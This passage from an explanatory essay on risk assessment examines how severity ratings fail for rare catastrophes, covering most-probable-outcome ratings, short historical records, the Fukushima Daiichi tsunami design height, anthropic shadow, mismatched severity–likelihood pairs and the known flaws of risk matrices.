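The criterion gives a catastrophic rating when an accident usually ends in disaster. ARMS lists mid-air collisions and collisions with terrain among its typical catastrophic accidents, and an officer rating a mid-air collision by its most probable outcome will choose the top row. The criterion fails when the same kind of accident is usually mild but occasionally disastrous. A safety measure that prevents every disaster but does not affect the mild accidents would then not lower the severity rating.

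### How the categories change the answer

The most probable outcome also depends on how assessors group the outcomes. Suppose an event has a 0.4 chance of ending in negligible harm, 0.3 in critical harm and 0.3 in catastrophic harm. The most probable category is negligible. If another team uses a shorter scale that merges critical and catastrophic into "severe", that category has a probability of 0.6, so the same event is rated severe.

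Splitting categories can have the same effect. If the first team divides negligible harm into "no injury" and "bruises", each with a probability of 0.2, critical and catastrophic harm tie for the most probable outcome.

The problem is worse for harm measured on a continuous scale, such as money. The Irish matrix puts losses under €1,000 in the lowest band and starts a new band at €10,000, €100,000 and €1 million. If a fault can cost anything up to €50,000, with every amount equally likely, about 2% of cases fall in the lowest band, 18% in the second and 80% in the third. The fault is therefore rated Moderate, because the third band is the widest of the three. On a scale with equal bands of €10,000, the five bands up to €50,000 would be equally probable.

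Fixing the scale in advance stops teams from choosing categories to get the rating they want, but the rating still depends on the scale. The median, which is the halfway point when outcomes are ordered from mildest to worst, is more stable. In the example with three categories, the median is critical before the merger and severe after it, so regrouping no longer turns negligible harm into severe harm. However, using the median doesn't make the criterion suitable for catastrophes. In the invented example, the median outcome is also no deaths.

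ERC also needs a boundary between accidents and other outcomes. Nisula counted minor injuries and damage as accident outcomes, although they fall outside ICAO's definition of an accident. On that broad definition, blown tyres might already count as minor damage and could be the most probable "accident". ERC avoids this because the assessor takes the actual outcome as given and considers how the event could have escalated further.

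### Anchoring

Starting from the most likely value can also distort an assessor's view of the other outcomes. People who begin with one number adjust it too little, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. In an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65.

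Project managers meet the same problem in three-point estimates, which give a low, a most likely and a high value for a cost or delay. *Effects of Heuristics on Risk Estimates* (Hopkinson, 2024) lists starting with the most likely value as a common fault. Estimators who do this concentrate on the scenario behind that value and neglect others, so their range is too narrow. Hopkinson writes from long experience as a project risk consultant and reports no new data, but his explanation fits the laboratory findings.

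A narrow range can greatly change the average. Suppose a delay would be zero at best, two weeks most likely and 30 weeks at worst. If the planner uses a triangular distribution, the average delay is the sum of the three values divided by three, or about 11 weeks. A planner who starts at two weeks and raises the worst case only to eight weeks gets an average of just over three weeks.

Project managers at least write down the high value, but an assessor who rates severity by the most probable outcome records only the anchor. Reviewers may later treat that rating as the size of the problem and adjust from it when they consider something worse.

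### Routine hazards and separate screening

Defenders of the criterion can accept all this and still use it for routine hazards, where the worst outcome isn't vastly worse than the usual one. Suppose that of 100 slips, 90 lead to one lost day of work, nine to 30 days and one to 200. The most probable loss is one day and the average is 5.6. The error is sizeable but limited, and an employer who knows about it can allow for it.

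Calling a hazard routine, however, means judging that it has no credible catastrophic outcome, and the most probable outcome can't support that judgement. Employers have plenty of experience with slips on office floors on which to base it, but a new technology's first few years of mild incidents would look much the same whether or not a disaster was possible.

Another reply is to screen for catastrophes separately. The team first identifies any credible outcomes that would be catastrophic and sends them for a fuller analysis, then rates the rest by what usually happens. This keeps everyday ratings believable without letting a mild typical outcome hide a possible catastrophe. It resembles the separate entries that the 2009 edition of the IEC standard recommends in some cases.

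This works only as well as the screen, which needs a credibility floor. With a floor of 1 in 2,000 a year, the screen would miss the outcome with 10,000 deaths in the invented example. The team should do the screening first, because once it has agreed that bruises are the typical outcome, it will probably consider only worst cases that are not much more severe.

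## Rating by the historical record

Under the historical-record criterion, assessors rate an event by the harm similar events have caused, so they don't have to imagine an accident or argue about whether it is credible.

Assessors using the historical record can rate severity by the worst past case, the typical one or the average. Suppose an assessor has a hundred years of records for an event that happens about once in ten years. Those records might contain nine harmless cases and one death.

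| Variant | Severity from this file | Value from the true probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Worst past case | 1 death | 10,000 deaths |
| Typical past case | no deaths | no deaths |
| Average past case | 0.1 deaths | about 11 deaths |

A short historical record is reliable only for estimating the typical severity, because a few cases are enough to show what usually happens. The worst case and the average both depend on outcomes that a short record is unlikely to contain. An assessor who rates a risk by its typical past severity is applying the most probable criterion, and will miss disasters for the same reason that criterion does.

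### Where guidance uses the record

The FAA uses history mainly to check whether predicted outcomes are credible. The July 2026 edition of its air traffic manual includes a step called "Review History", in which panels ask whether anyone has made similar changes to the airspace system, what happened afterwards, and how that experience affects the credibility of the outcomes they have identified. If numerical data also support those outcomes, the panel can base severity on statistics, which the FAA says will make its members' determinations "more objective".

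This check can support either keeping an outcome on the list or removing it. The manual counts as an effect any harmful outcome that "has occurred or can be expected to occur", so a past accident is a strong reason to keep an outcome. A panel that finds 20 similar changes and no accidents may take this as a reason to remove one. The FAA's step doesn't set a minimum length for the record, although the case for removal depends heavily on that length.

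The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) instead uses local history to rate likelihood. In *Conducting Risk Assessment*, a page from a FEMA training course, planners rate how likely each hazard is from 1 to 5, using their knowledge of the area and its past. A place that has had wildland fires will probably have more. The middle rating covers hazards with a 30–60% chance of occurring in the next five years, and a local record can be good evidence of how likely those are. Even a hazard with a 30% chance would be missing from a 50-year record only about 3% of the time.

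### What a clean record can rule out

Rare outcomes need much longer records. Suppose a surgeon has performed $n$ operations without a particular disaster. If each operation independently carries a probability $p$ of that disaster, the chance of a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

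The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this *rule of three* to surgeons with more than 30 cases who read of a zero complication rate or haven't yet had a disaster themselves. After 100 operations without a complication, the upper limit is 3%, so the surgeon can't rule out a death rate of one in 50.

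The same reasoning works for time. After $T$ years without an outcome, the upper limit on its yearly rate is about $3/T$, if the rate is constant. For the three credibility floors used earlier, an assessor would need these records to show that an outcome falls below the floor:

| Credibility floor, per year | Years without the outcome |
|---|---|
| 1 in 30 | 90 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 |

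Thirty years without an outcome, the lifetime of a typical air traffic control system, only bring the upper limit on its rate down to 1 in 10 a year. Airlines can establish a lower limit by pooling their experience. A fleet that flies 20 million hours a year needs 15 years without an outcome to show that its rate is below 1 in 100 million flight hours. The same fleet would need 1,500 years to show that the rate is below 1 in 10 billion, as the FAA's Extremely Improbable category requires.

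In the invented example, outcomes with 100 or more deaths happen once in 1,000 years. A 20-year record therefore has a 98% chance ($e^{-20/1000}$) of containing none. It has an 82% chance of containing no deaths and a 14% chance of not containing the event at all. Two harmless events in the record would be almost no evidence that the event is mild, because the exact formula would still give an upper limit of 78% on the probability that the next one kills somebody.

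However, the upper limit is a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a deliberately conservative limit may backfire when people use it in later decisions. Suppose a hospital compares a new operation that has had no deaths in 30 patients with an old one that has had 50 deaths in 1,000. If it uses the upper limit of 10% (3/30) for the new operation and the observed rate of 5% for the old one, it will choose the old one, even though no patient has died from the new one.

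The paper recommends a Bayesian estimate, in which the analyst starts from a *prior*, a distribution that expresses what people knew before the first case, and updates it with the record. It favours priors based on real information, such as results from similar operations, because supposedly neutral priors can give different estimates. After 30 cases without the event, a prior that treats every probability as equally likely gives an estimate of 3.1%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard neutral choice, gives 1.6%.

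*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several upper limits makes the result even more pessimistic. Suppose engineers test two safety barriers 300 times each without a failure and use the 95% upper limit of 1% as the failure rate for both. If both barriers failed that often, two clean records would occur only once in 400 attempts, rather than the one in 20 that a 95% limit suggests. Using a prior avoids this problem but still requires judgement, because the prior largely determines the answer when the record is short.

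### Records with a heavy tail

If a historical record contains ten events, the next event has a 1 in 11 chance of being the worst so far, because each of the 11 is equally likely to be the worst. There is a 50% chance that at least one of the next ten events will be worse than all of the first ten. These figures hold for any distribution of severity, provided the events are drawn from it independently and no two are equally severe.

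How far the new event exceeds the old record depends on the tail. The next tallest person in a town will probably be only slightly taller than the last, but losses from disasters often have much heavier tails. A common model for them is the *Pareto distribution*. With an exponent of 1, the probability that an event is larger than $x$ is

$$P(X > x) = \frac{x_{\min}}{x}$$

where $x_{\min}$ is the smallest size the model covers. Half of all events exceed twice the minimum, one in ten exceeds ten times the minimum, and one in 1,000 exceeds 1,000 times the minimum. The median size of the largest of ten events is the value of $x/x_{\min}$ for which $(1 - x_{\min}/x)^{10} = 0.5$, or about 15.

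An assessor who rates by the worst of ten past events would therefore typically use 15 times the minimum. Doubling that figure for safety offers limited protection, because an event that breaks the record has a 50% chance of being at least twice as large as the old record and a 10% chance of being at least ten times as large.

The average has a worse problem. Events between 1 and 10 times the minimum contribute about 2.3 minimum-sized losses to the mean. Events between 10 and 100 times the minimum are a tenth as common and ten times as large, so they contribute another 2.3, and so does every further tenfold range. The sum never settles:

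$$\int_{1}^{M} x \cdot \frac{1}{x^2}\,dx = \ln M \to \infty$$

This distribution has no finite mean, so the average of a longer record tends to be higher. The average is typically about 4 times the minimum for ten events and about 9 times for 1,000.

Real harm has an upper limit, if only because the population is finite. If that limit is a million times the minimum, and any larger event in the model is counted as that size, the mean is finite, at about 15 times the minimum. The average of ten events would still be too low roughly nine times in ten, because most of the mean comes from events too rare to appear in such a short record.

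In the invented example, about 99 out of 100 files with ten events have an average below the true figure of 11 deaths per event. Most of the others include the 10,000-death outcome, which raises the average to about 1,000 deaths, or about 90 times the true figure. An assessor who uses the average will therefore almost always underestimate the severity until a disaster happens, and then overestimate it.

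The exponent matters a great deal. With an exponent of 2, the mean exists, the largest of ten events is typically about 4 times the minimum, and one event in 1,000 exceeds only about 32 times the minimum. But with ten events, the standard error of the usual estimate is about a third of the estimate. An assessor who estimates an exponent of 1.5 from ten events can't exclude 1, so can't tell whether the mean exists.

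### The design wave at Fukushima Daiichi

TEPCO's original tsunami defences at Fukushima Daiichi are an example of rating by the worst past event. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), TEPCO took its design height of 3.122 metres from the water level at Onahama Port, 50 kilometres to the south, during the tsunami that followed Chile's 1960 earthquake. TEPCO put the seawater pumps at 4 metres and the main buildings of Units 1–4 at 10 metres. All these heights are measured from the local reference level.

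Engineers in other countries also relied on historical records in the 1960s, but they usually assumed an earthquake stronger than the largest on record, occurring as close to the site as possible. The IAEA says this compensated for missing data, because designers commonly plan for events that recur about once in 10,000 years and the available records are far shorter. The Japanese assessment relied on a few hundred years of records and added no comparable margins. By the rule of three, even 300 years without an event are consistent with an average of one event a century.

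The historical record showed no large earthquake in the deep-sea trench directly off Fukushima, so for decades assessors did not assume one there. In 2002, TEPCO adopted a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers and ran 145 simulations, varying details such as the position and angle of the fault. But the method based its earthquake sources on historical tsunamis, so none of the simulations placed an earthquake in that part of the trench.

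| Year | Basis of the estimate | Water level, metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Level at Onahama in the 1960 Chilean tsunami | 3.1 |
| 2002 | Simulations with historical sources near Japan | 5.7 |
| 2009 | Same method, newer seabed and tide data | 6.1 |
| 2008–2009 | Reconstruction of a tsunami in the year 869 | 9.2 |
| 2008 | Source model of an 1896 earthquake, moved south to the trench off Fukushima | 15.7 |
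| 2011 | The actual tsunami | 15.5 |

The last two rows give the flooding on land, while the others give the water level at the shore. The 2008 calculation with the relocated source gave a maximum of 10.2 metres in front of the reactor units, still enough to submerge the pumps.

In 2007, a government disaster council considered an earthquake in the gap but left it out because it was unclear whether anyone could assume a source where no earthquake had occurred. TEPCO cited the lack of a historical record as one reason for not building interim defences. The licensed design height was still 3.122 metres when the tsunami struck.

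TEPCO noted afterwards that the magnitude 9.0 earthquake of March 2011 was the largest in Japan's recorded history. The seawalls held back a first wave of 4–5 metres, but a much larger one overwhelmed them about ten minutes later, according to the IAEA Director General's report. TEPCO's *Result of the investigation on Tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* estimates that the water was 4–5 metres deep on most of the ocean side of the main buildings. Small errors matter when rating floods by the historical record, because a wave slightly above ground level can disable equipment that a wave slightly below it wouldn't reach.

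The Onagawa plant, about 120 kilometres to the north, started with an even lower estimate. Its owner used historical literature to set a design level of 2–3 metres for the first unit in 1970, then raised it to 9.1 metres in 1987 and 13.6 metres in 2002. The 2011 tsunami reached 13.8 metres, so the original historical estimate was just as wrong there, but the main buildings stood on ground at 14.8 metres and the reactors shut down safely.

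### Which past cases count?

TEPCO's estimate depended on its reference class. The worst past earthquake varies greatly with the area an assessor considers:

| Reference class | Largest earthquake before 2011 | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Sea off Fukushima | 1938 | 7.9 |
| Japan Trench | 869 (estimated) | 8.4 |
| Pacific rim | Chile, 1960 | 9.5 |

Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, and the Chilean earthquake released roughly 250 times as much energy as the 1938 one. The IAEA concludes that engineers could have postulated a magnitude above 9 for the Japan Trench by using "global analogues", meaning similar places elsewhere in the world. Chile's earthquake and a magnitude 9.2 earthquake in Alaska in 1964 both occurred on the same Pacific belt in the decade when TEPCO chose its design height. TEPCO used the wave that crossed the ocean from Chile, but did not use the earthquake to estimate what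 the much closer Japan Trench might produce.

The right class of past events to compare with is easier to see in hindsight. Before 2011, most Japanese scientists thought the Japan Trench couldn't generate a magnitude 9 earthquake, so they had a reason to treat Chile, where one had occurred, as a different case. Any broad class includes cases that differ in some important way, and a narrow one may leave too few to learn from. An officer rating Nisula's landing, for instance, could compare it with every runway overrun, but if she leaves out the aircraft that stopped in time, overruns will look more typical than they are.

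Adding cases to the reference class can only raise the worst past case or leave it unchanged, whereas the average and the typical case can move either way. A team that rates by the worst past case can therefore get a lower severity rating by arguing for a narrower class. Choosing the class before looking at the outcomes makes this harder, and showing the rating for two or three plausible classes lets a reviewer see how much the rating depends on the choice of class.

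### Changed systems and missing reports

A change to a system can make its earlier record irrelevant. Suppose a machine has completed 3,000 runs without a serious failure, but engineers replaced its control software before the last 300. The full record gives an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the chance of a serious failure per run, while the runs since the change give a limit of 1 in 100. The earlier runs still count only if the software could neither cause nor prevent the failure, and engineers can't determine that from the record. The FAA recommends that panels start from previous work when they reassess equipment, but account for any differences in how the new system functions and document them.

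Missing reports distort the file in less obvious ways. If staff in the invented example report every fatal event but only one in 20 harmless ones, the file for 1,000 events will contain 100 fatal cases and 45 harmless ones. The typical case on file then has one death rather than none, and the average is about 76 deaths instead of 11. If people hide serious cases and report trivial ones, the file understates severity instead. The assessor can't tell from the file alone which has happened, and the same is true for records of AI incidents.

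Incomplete reporting raises the upper limit on the failure rate even when the record contains no failures. If staff would report only half of all failures, a record with none in $n$ runs gives a limit of about $6/n$ instead of $3/n$. Near misses can add evidence when few failures are recorded, but they are harmless by definition, so people may not bother to report them.

### When nobody survives to keep the record

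Some outcomes could be missing from every record because they would have killed everyone able to record them. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people who use past catastrophes to estimate the risk of human extinction will therefore underestimate it.

Their simplest model has two probabilities: $P$, that a catastrophe occurs in some past period, and $Q$, that humanity survives if it does. They used $P = 0.5$ and $Q = 0.1$ for a huge volcanic eruption over a million years of human evolution. Imagine 1,000 planets with those odds. The eruption occurs on 500 of them and leaves survivors on 50. The other 500 escape it. Of the 550 planets where anyone is left to study the rocks, 50 have the eruption in their past, or about 9%. The true probability is 50%, which is 5.5 times higher. In general, the ratio is

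$$\frac{P}{P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{survivors})} = \frac{1 - P + PQ}{Q}$$

and it grows without limit as $Q$ approaches zero. An event that always kills everyone never appears in any survivor's past, however common it is.

Survivorship can bias frequency estimates for hazards that could have wiped out humanity or its ancestors, when those estimates rely mostly on traces on Earth. Ćirković and colleagues list asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and extreme solar flares among these hazards. If a 100-kilometre object had hit Earth in the last million years, humans would not exist to find the crater. Erosion also removes traces, but correcting for erosion doesn't correct for survivorship. Counting asteroids near Earth's orbit can help because it doesn't rely on craters.

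Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that people couldn't discover a catastrophe in their past that had permanently wiped out life on Earth, but denies that this biases estimates made from the historical record. An example in the online post *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* illustrates one reason for denying it. The example assumes equal odds that the danger of nuclear extinction during the Cold War was high or low, with a 1% chance that humanity would survive if the danger was high and a 90% chance if it was low. Survival is then 90 times more likely if the danger was low, so knowing that humanity survived lowers the probability of high danger from 50% to about 1.1%. If survivors had to disregard their survival, the probability would stay at 50%.

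Both sides can accept the arithmetic about the planets but disagree about whether survivors should treat their own existence as evidence. Suppose the alternative to the dangerous planets is 1,000 safer ones, where the eruption has a probability of only 1%. The dangerous group has 500 planets with no eruption in their past, and the safer group has 990. An observer initially thinks the two groups equally likely, then finds no eruption in her planet's past. If she counts her existence as evidence, she now puts the chance that she lives on a dangerous planet at 34%. If she takes her existence for granted, she compares only the share of inhabited planets with a clean record, which is 91% in the dangerous group and 99.9% in the safer one, and her estimate falls only to 48%.

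The objection seems right in this example, since the safer planets produce more observers with clean records. Other assumptions about which observers to count can give different answers, and the question remains open. It makes little difference to most severity ratings, because a disaster that killed 10,000 people would leave many people alive to record it. If no such disaster appears in a 20-year file, the short period is enough to explain its absence.

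### What the record does better than judgement

A past case proves that an outcome is possible. If three controls have already failed together, a panel has to explain what has changed before it can call another joint failure incredible. The record also includes failures from causes that nobody thought to list. If a power cut disables three supposedly independent controls, the panel can count the joint failure without knowing about the shared cause.

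Outsiders can check a historical record more easily than an expert's opinion, provided they have access to it. For common outcomes, few methods are better. An employer with 10,000 reported slips can count how many broke a bone instead of asking a workshop of experts for an estimate.

A longer record can correct expert estimates, even for rare events. In 2006, TEPCO tested a probabilistic method that gave a yearly rate between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million for a tsunami above 10 metres at Fukushima Daiichi, although the company didn't treat this as the actual frequency. Sediment, however, pointed to a large tsunami in 869, less than 1,200 years before the 2011 accident. TEPCO found traces of it in two of five boreholes near its two Fukushima plants but wanted further study before relying on them. The IAEA describes the flood levels in 869 as similar to those of March 2011.

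An assessor can use the worst past case as the minimum severity, and lower it only if the system has changed in a way that rules that outcome out. The absence of a worse outcome from the record should count against that outcome only when the record is long enough, or pooled from enough comparable systems, to show that its probability is below the minimum for a credible outcome.

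## Joining severity to likelihood

A severity rating describes how bad one outcome would be, so judging the risk also requires knowing how likely that same outcome is. Assessors can easily pair the severity of the worst outcome with the likelihood of the event that might lead to it, because most forms have one box for severity and one for likelihood, and assessors usually know more about the event than about its worst outcomes. For instance, an airline's maintenance records can show how often brakes underperform, but they rarely show how often this kills everyone aboard.

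### Mismatched pairs

In the invented example, an event happens once in ten years and causes about 1.1 deaths a year on average. A team that multiplies a severity by a likelihood could get any of these results:

| Severity | Likelihood, per year | Implied deaths per year | Compared with the true figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 deaths | 0.1 (the event) | 1,000 | about 900 times too high |
| 10,000 deaths | 0.0001 (that outcome) | 1 | 91% of it |
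| 100 deaths | 0.001 (100 deaths or more) | 0.1 | about 11 times too low |
| 1 death | 0.01 (1 death or more) | 0.01 | about 110 times too low |
| 11 deaths (the average) | 0.1 (the event) | 1.1 | correct |

Multiplying 10,000 deaths by the event's rate counts every event as killing 10,000 people, although only one in 1,000 does. Multiplying by the rate of events that kill 10,000 leaves out only the 9% of expected deaths that come from milder outcomes.

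A team would set the severity at 100 deaths if its credibility floor excluded the worst outcome. The exceedance rate of 1 in 1,000 a year would still include disasters that kill 10,000 people, but the team would count each of them as 100 deaths. Rating the most likely accident is worse, because the team then counts every disaster as one death. The event's overall rate should be paired with its average severity, which assessors seldom know when the tail is heavy.

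Some published guidance can lead to this mismatch. Mamuji and Etkin (2019), in *Disaster Risk Analysis Part 2*, describe the 1995 edition of NFPA 1600, a disaster management standard from the US National Fire Protection Association. Planners first rated the "worst credible result" of a disaster scenario, then estimated a probability for the hazard. A planner who followed this procedure literally would combine 10,000 deaths with the hazard's probability of 10% a year, on the border between the standard's "possible" and "likely" categories. The probability of 10,000 deaths is 0.01% a year, which falls in the "unlikely" category.

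A team has to estimate the likelihood of the outcome itself, not just of the first failure. The FAA suggests treating likelihood as the joint probability of all the failures and events that lead to an outcome of a particular severity. For Nisula's landing, suppose the brakes fall short once in 100,000 landings, one shortfall in 100 ends in an overrun, and one overrun in 200 kills everyone aboard. Multiplying these probabilities gives one total loss in 2 billion landings. An officer who used the rate of brake shortfalls as the likelihood of a total loss would overstate the risk by a factor of 20,000. If each landing represents two flight hours, the mistake moves the total loss up four categories on the FAA's likelihood scale, from Improbable to Infrequent.

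The rate also depends on the team's denominator, which for the FAA is the flight hours exposed to the hazard. Suppose a fault causes one accident a year, and only in fog, in a fleet that flies 10 million hours a year, 1 million of them in fog. The rate is one per 10 million flight hours overall but one per 1 million flight hours in fog, which is one category higher. Both figures are correct, so anyone comparing two hazards should use the same denominator for both.

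### Rating every credible effect

The FAA has its air traffic panels rate every credible effect and look for the highest risk, because the worst effect is often very unlikely and a milder one that happens more often may carry more risk. The two effects may also need different remedies. For example, a better runway surface would prevent some overruns, while a faster fire service would save lives in the worst ones.

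In the invented example, the worst outcome contributes the most expected deaths, so it sets the rating. If it were 100 times rarer, it would contribute only 0.01 deaths a year, and the outcome with 100 deaths, which contributes 0.09, would set the rating. The panel doesn't have to choose in advance between the worst outcome and the usual one, but it still needs a credibility floor to decide which effects to include.

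Taking the highest risk instead of the sum understates the total, but only by a limited amount. If a panel lists five effects, the largest contributes at least a fifth of the total, so the result is at most five times too low. This assumes that the panel measures risk as expected harm and has left nothing important off its list. By contrast, pairing the worst severity with the event's rate was off by a factor of about 900.

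The FAA has a partial remedy for this loss. If an effect falls close to the line between two risk levels, the team should consider adding the probabilities of all more severe effects to that effect's probability. Suppose the line for Hazardous effects is at 1 in 100 million flight hours, and a team estimates the Hazardous effect at 0.8 in 100 million and the Catastrophic one at 0.4 in 100 million. The Hazardous effect alone is below its line, but the exceedance rate (the rate of effects at least that severe) is 1.2 per 100 million flight hours, which is above it.

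The FAA recommends modelling effects that are too rare for useful statistics. In its 2024 guidance, it also limits how far judgement can lower a likelihood rating. A team that uses the agency's calendar-based scale and relies mainly on opinion can't put an effect in the lowest category, which covers effects expected less than once in 1,000 years.

Air traffic panels disregard the likelihood estimate for some catastrophic effects. The FAA normally treats a Catastrophic effect with an Extremely Improbable likelihood as medium risk. But it rates the risk as high, however unlikely the effect seems, if the effect results from a *single-point failure*, where one part can bring down the whole system, or a *common-cause failure*, where one fault disables several parts. For example, two computers running the same software can fail together from the same bug. Very low estimates usually depend on failures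 being independent, and failures with a shared cause are not.

### Splitting one hazard into several

A team can also lower a rating by splitting one hazard into several. Suppose brake faults cause a catastrophic overrun once in 20 million flight hours, which the FAA would call Remote. If the team lists ten kinds of brake fault as separate hazards with equal rates, each causes an overrun once in 200 million flight hours and drops to Extremely Remote, although the passengers are no safer. The FAA warns its teams against unnecessarily dividing hazards with similar causes, controls or effects, because this can turn a few higher-risk hazards into many lower-risk ones.

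Measuring likelihood per flight hour prevents some kinds of splitting from lowering the rate. If the team divides the hazard among ten equally busy airports, each airport has a tenth of the overruns and a tenth of the flight hours, so the rate stays the same. Dividing by cause still lowers the rate, because each cause accounts for only some of the overruns but is measured against all the flight hours. When a register states likelihood per year, both kinds of splitting lower the rate. For example, a hospital that lists patient falls separately for each of ten similar wards would get ten yearly rates, each a tenth of the total.

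Splitting some hazards into separate entries is useful. The FAA wants teams to record operating conditions separately when they call for different safeguards, and a single entry for "brake faults" might hide the one fault that needs urgent repair. The FAA also has teams consider whether several minor failures could combine into something worse. A reviewer can allow for splitting by adding the rates of all entries that lead to the same outcome.

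### What the matrix adds

Even correctly paired ratings can give misleading results in a risk matrix. Krisper's *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) lists 24 problems with the method and argues for abandoning it. Many of these build on work by Anthony Cox, whose 2008 paper *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* set out conditions that a sensible matrix should meet.

One problem is *range compression*, in which a single category covers a wide range of values. The lowest likelihood category in the FAA air traffic manual runs from 1 in a billion down to 1 in 100 trillion, so two outcomes in it can differ in likelihood by a factor of 100,000. The top severity category has no upper limit, so rare catastrophes fall in the corner of the matrix where both categories are widest.

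Severity categories based on money have the same problem. *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (2013), a paper on the oil and gas industry by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel, gives an example in which the top category starts at $20 million. A loss of $50 billion, roughly what BP lost in the Macondo blowout, would receive the same score as one of just over $20 million.

Categories also hide uncertainty. As Krisper points out, an assessor whose estimate spans several categories can't record that in a single cell. Suppose a team thinks there is a 90% chance that a disaster happens once in a million years and a 10% chance that it happens once in 1,000 years. The average of the two rates, weighted by these probabilities, is about once in 10,000 years. If the team enters the category it thinks most likely, its figure is 100 times too low. This ignores the less likely but higher rate,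 just as the most probable criterion ignores less likely but more severe outcomes.

Many organisations number the severity and likelihood categories and multiply the two numbers to get a score. Krisper objects that the numbers are only labels for ranks, so multiplying them has no mathematical basis. To see what can go wrong in the invented example, suppose each step on both five-point scales represents a factor of ten. Severity runs from 1 (one death) to 5 (10,000 deaths), and likelihood from 1 (once in 10,000 years) to 5 (once a year), with each rate rounded to the nearest step.

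| Outcome | Severity | Likelihood | Product | Sum | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 death | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0.009 |
| 100 deaths | 3 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 deaths | 5 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 1 |

The outcome with 100 deaths has the highest product of severity and likelihood ranks, although the outcome with 10,000 deaths causes 11 times as many deaths on average. A panel that rated every effect and took the highest score would still choose the wrong outcome. Multiplying ranks favours outcomes in the middle of both scales over severe but unlikely ones, such as rare catastrophes.

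Adding the ranks gives the right order here because every step is a factor of ten. The ranks therefore work like logarithms, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. Krisper's objection is too broad, since it holds for scales with uneven steps but not for scales like these.

Numbering the categories in the opposite direction can also change the ranking. Some organisations use 1 for the worst category, so a low product means a high risk. The products in the example then become 15 for one death, 12 for 100 deaths and 5 for 10,000, which ranks the worst outcome first. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found both conventions in use, according to SPE. They also found that small changes in the category limits could produce large changes in the ranking.

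Published examples show reversals in both directions. Krisper compares a car that leaks half a litre of oil a week with an aircraft that leaks 100 litres every six months. The car scores 6 and the aircraft 4, although the aircraft leaks 200 litres a year and the car only about 26. (Krisper gives about 100 litres for the car, which is a slip that understates the problem.)

In an example Krisper takes from Cox, the more frequent leak is underrated instead. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably fall in the top frequency category of MIL-STD-882C, so the larger spill gets the higher risk rating, even though the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much.

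Cox's conditions were meant to prevent such results. According to Krisper's explanation, every risk in the highest class should be greater than every risk in the lowest, a small change in an estimate shouldn't move a risk straight from one of these classes to the other, and risks in the same class should be roughly equal. Cox proved that a matrix can't meet these aims in full.

The most consistent matrices with equal-width categories and three colours rate every outcome in the lowest likelihood category as low risk, however severe it is. That category starts at zero, so it includes outcomes that will almost never happen and can't be high risk throughout. The FAA's air traffic matrix instead rates the rarest catastrophes as medium or high risk. This is more cautious, but it gives a catastrophe expected once in 100 trillion flight hours at least the same risk level as one expected once in a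 billion.

Krisper reports that Cox also found that a matrix can do worse than random ranking if severity and likelihood are negatively correlated. This is a serious problem for rare catastrophes, because the more severe outcomes of an event are often less likely.

Cox wants scores that match the expected loss, but Mamuji and Etkin think expected loss itself can understate a catastrophe, so even multiplying severity by likelihood exactly wouldn't answer their objection. They imagine a community that faces two risks, each with an average loss of 1% of its assets a year. One causes a small loss every year, and the community recovers. The other strikes about once in 100 years and destroys nearly everything, so the community may never recover. They call treating the two as equal a "false equivalence".

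### Studies of real ratings

In *Cognitive Biases in the Risk Matrix*, Siefert and Smith (2010) examined 1,412 initial ratings from two industrial programmes. The ratings covered risks to cost, schedule and technical performance on five-point scales. They say only that the data came from industry, though Siefert worked for Boeing.

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 58 | 272 | 754 | 288 | 40 |
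| Consequence | 20 | 145 | 538 | 599 | 110 |

More than half of the likelihood ratings were 3, and only 7% were at either end of the scale. Consequence ratings were higher, with 81% at 3 or 4. Siefert and Smith attribute the pattern to bias. They argue that likelihood ratings are pulled towards the middle because people overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones, and that fear, novelty and a lack of control push consequence ratings up.

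The data fit this explanation but don't establish it, because nobody knew the true risks. The two researchers compared the ratings with a normal distribution, and real risks needn't follow one. Engineers might also leave trivial problems out of a risk register, which would produce few low ratings for consequence without any bias. The data also don't show whether the engineers rated the worst outcome or the usual one, or whether likelihood referred to the event or the outcome.

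Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel studied published risk matrices. According to SPE, they searched a database of petroleum engineering papers and found 527 on the subject. They kept those from 2000 onwards that both recommended and demonstrated a matrix, then dropped repeated examples, which left 30. Most of the papers they examined had matrices in which some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones. Five of the 30 used scales on which a lower score meant a higher risk. The team found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions, but that doesn't prove that they don't.

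Mamuji and Etkin surveyed the hazard mitigation plans of all 50 US states and 13 Canadian provinces and territories, along with nine risk registers, mostly national. They recorded how each document defined risk and, where it gave numbers, its rarest probability category. They concluded that many emergency management organisations systematically underestimate risk because they leave out rare events, use categories that are too coarse, or treat frequent small losses as equivalent to rare large ones.

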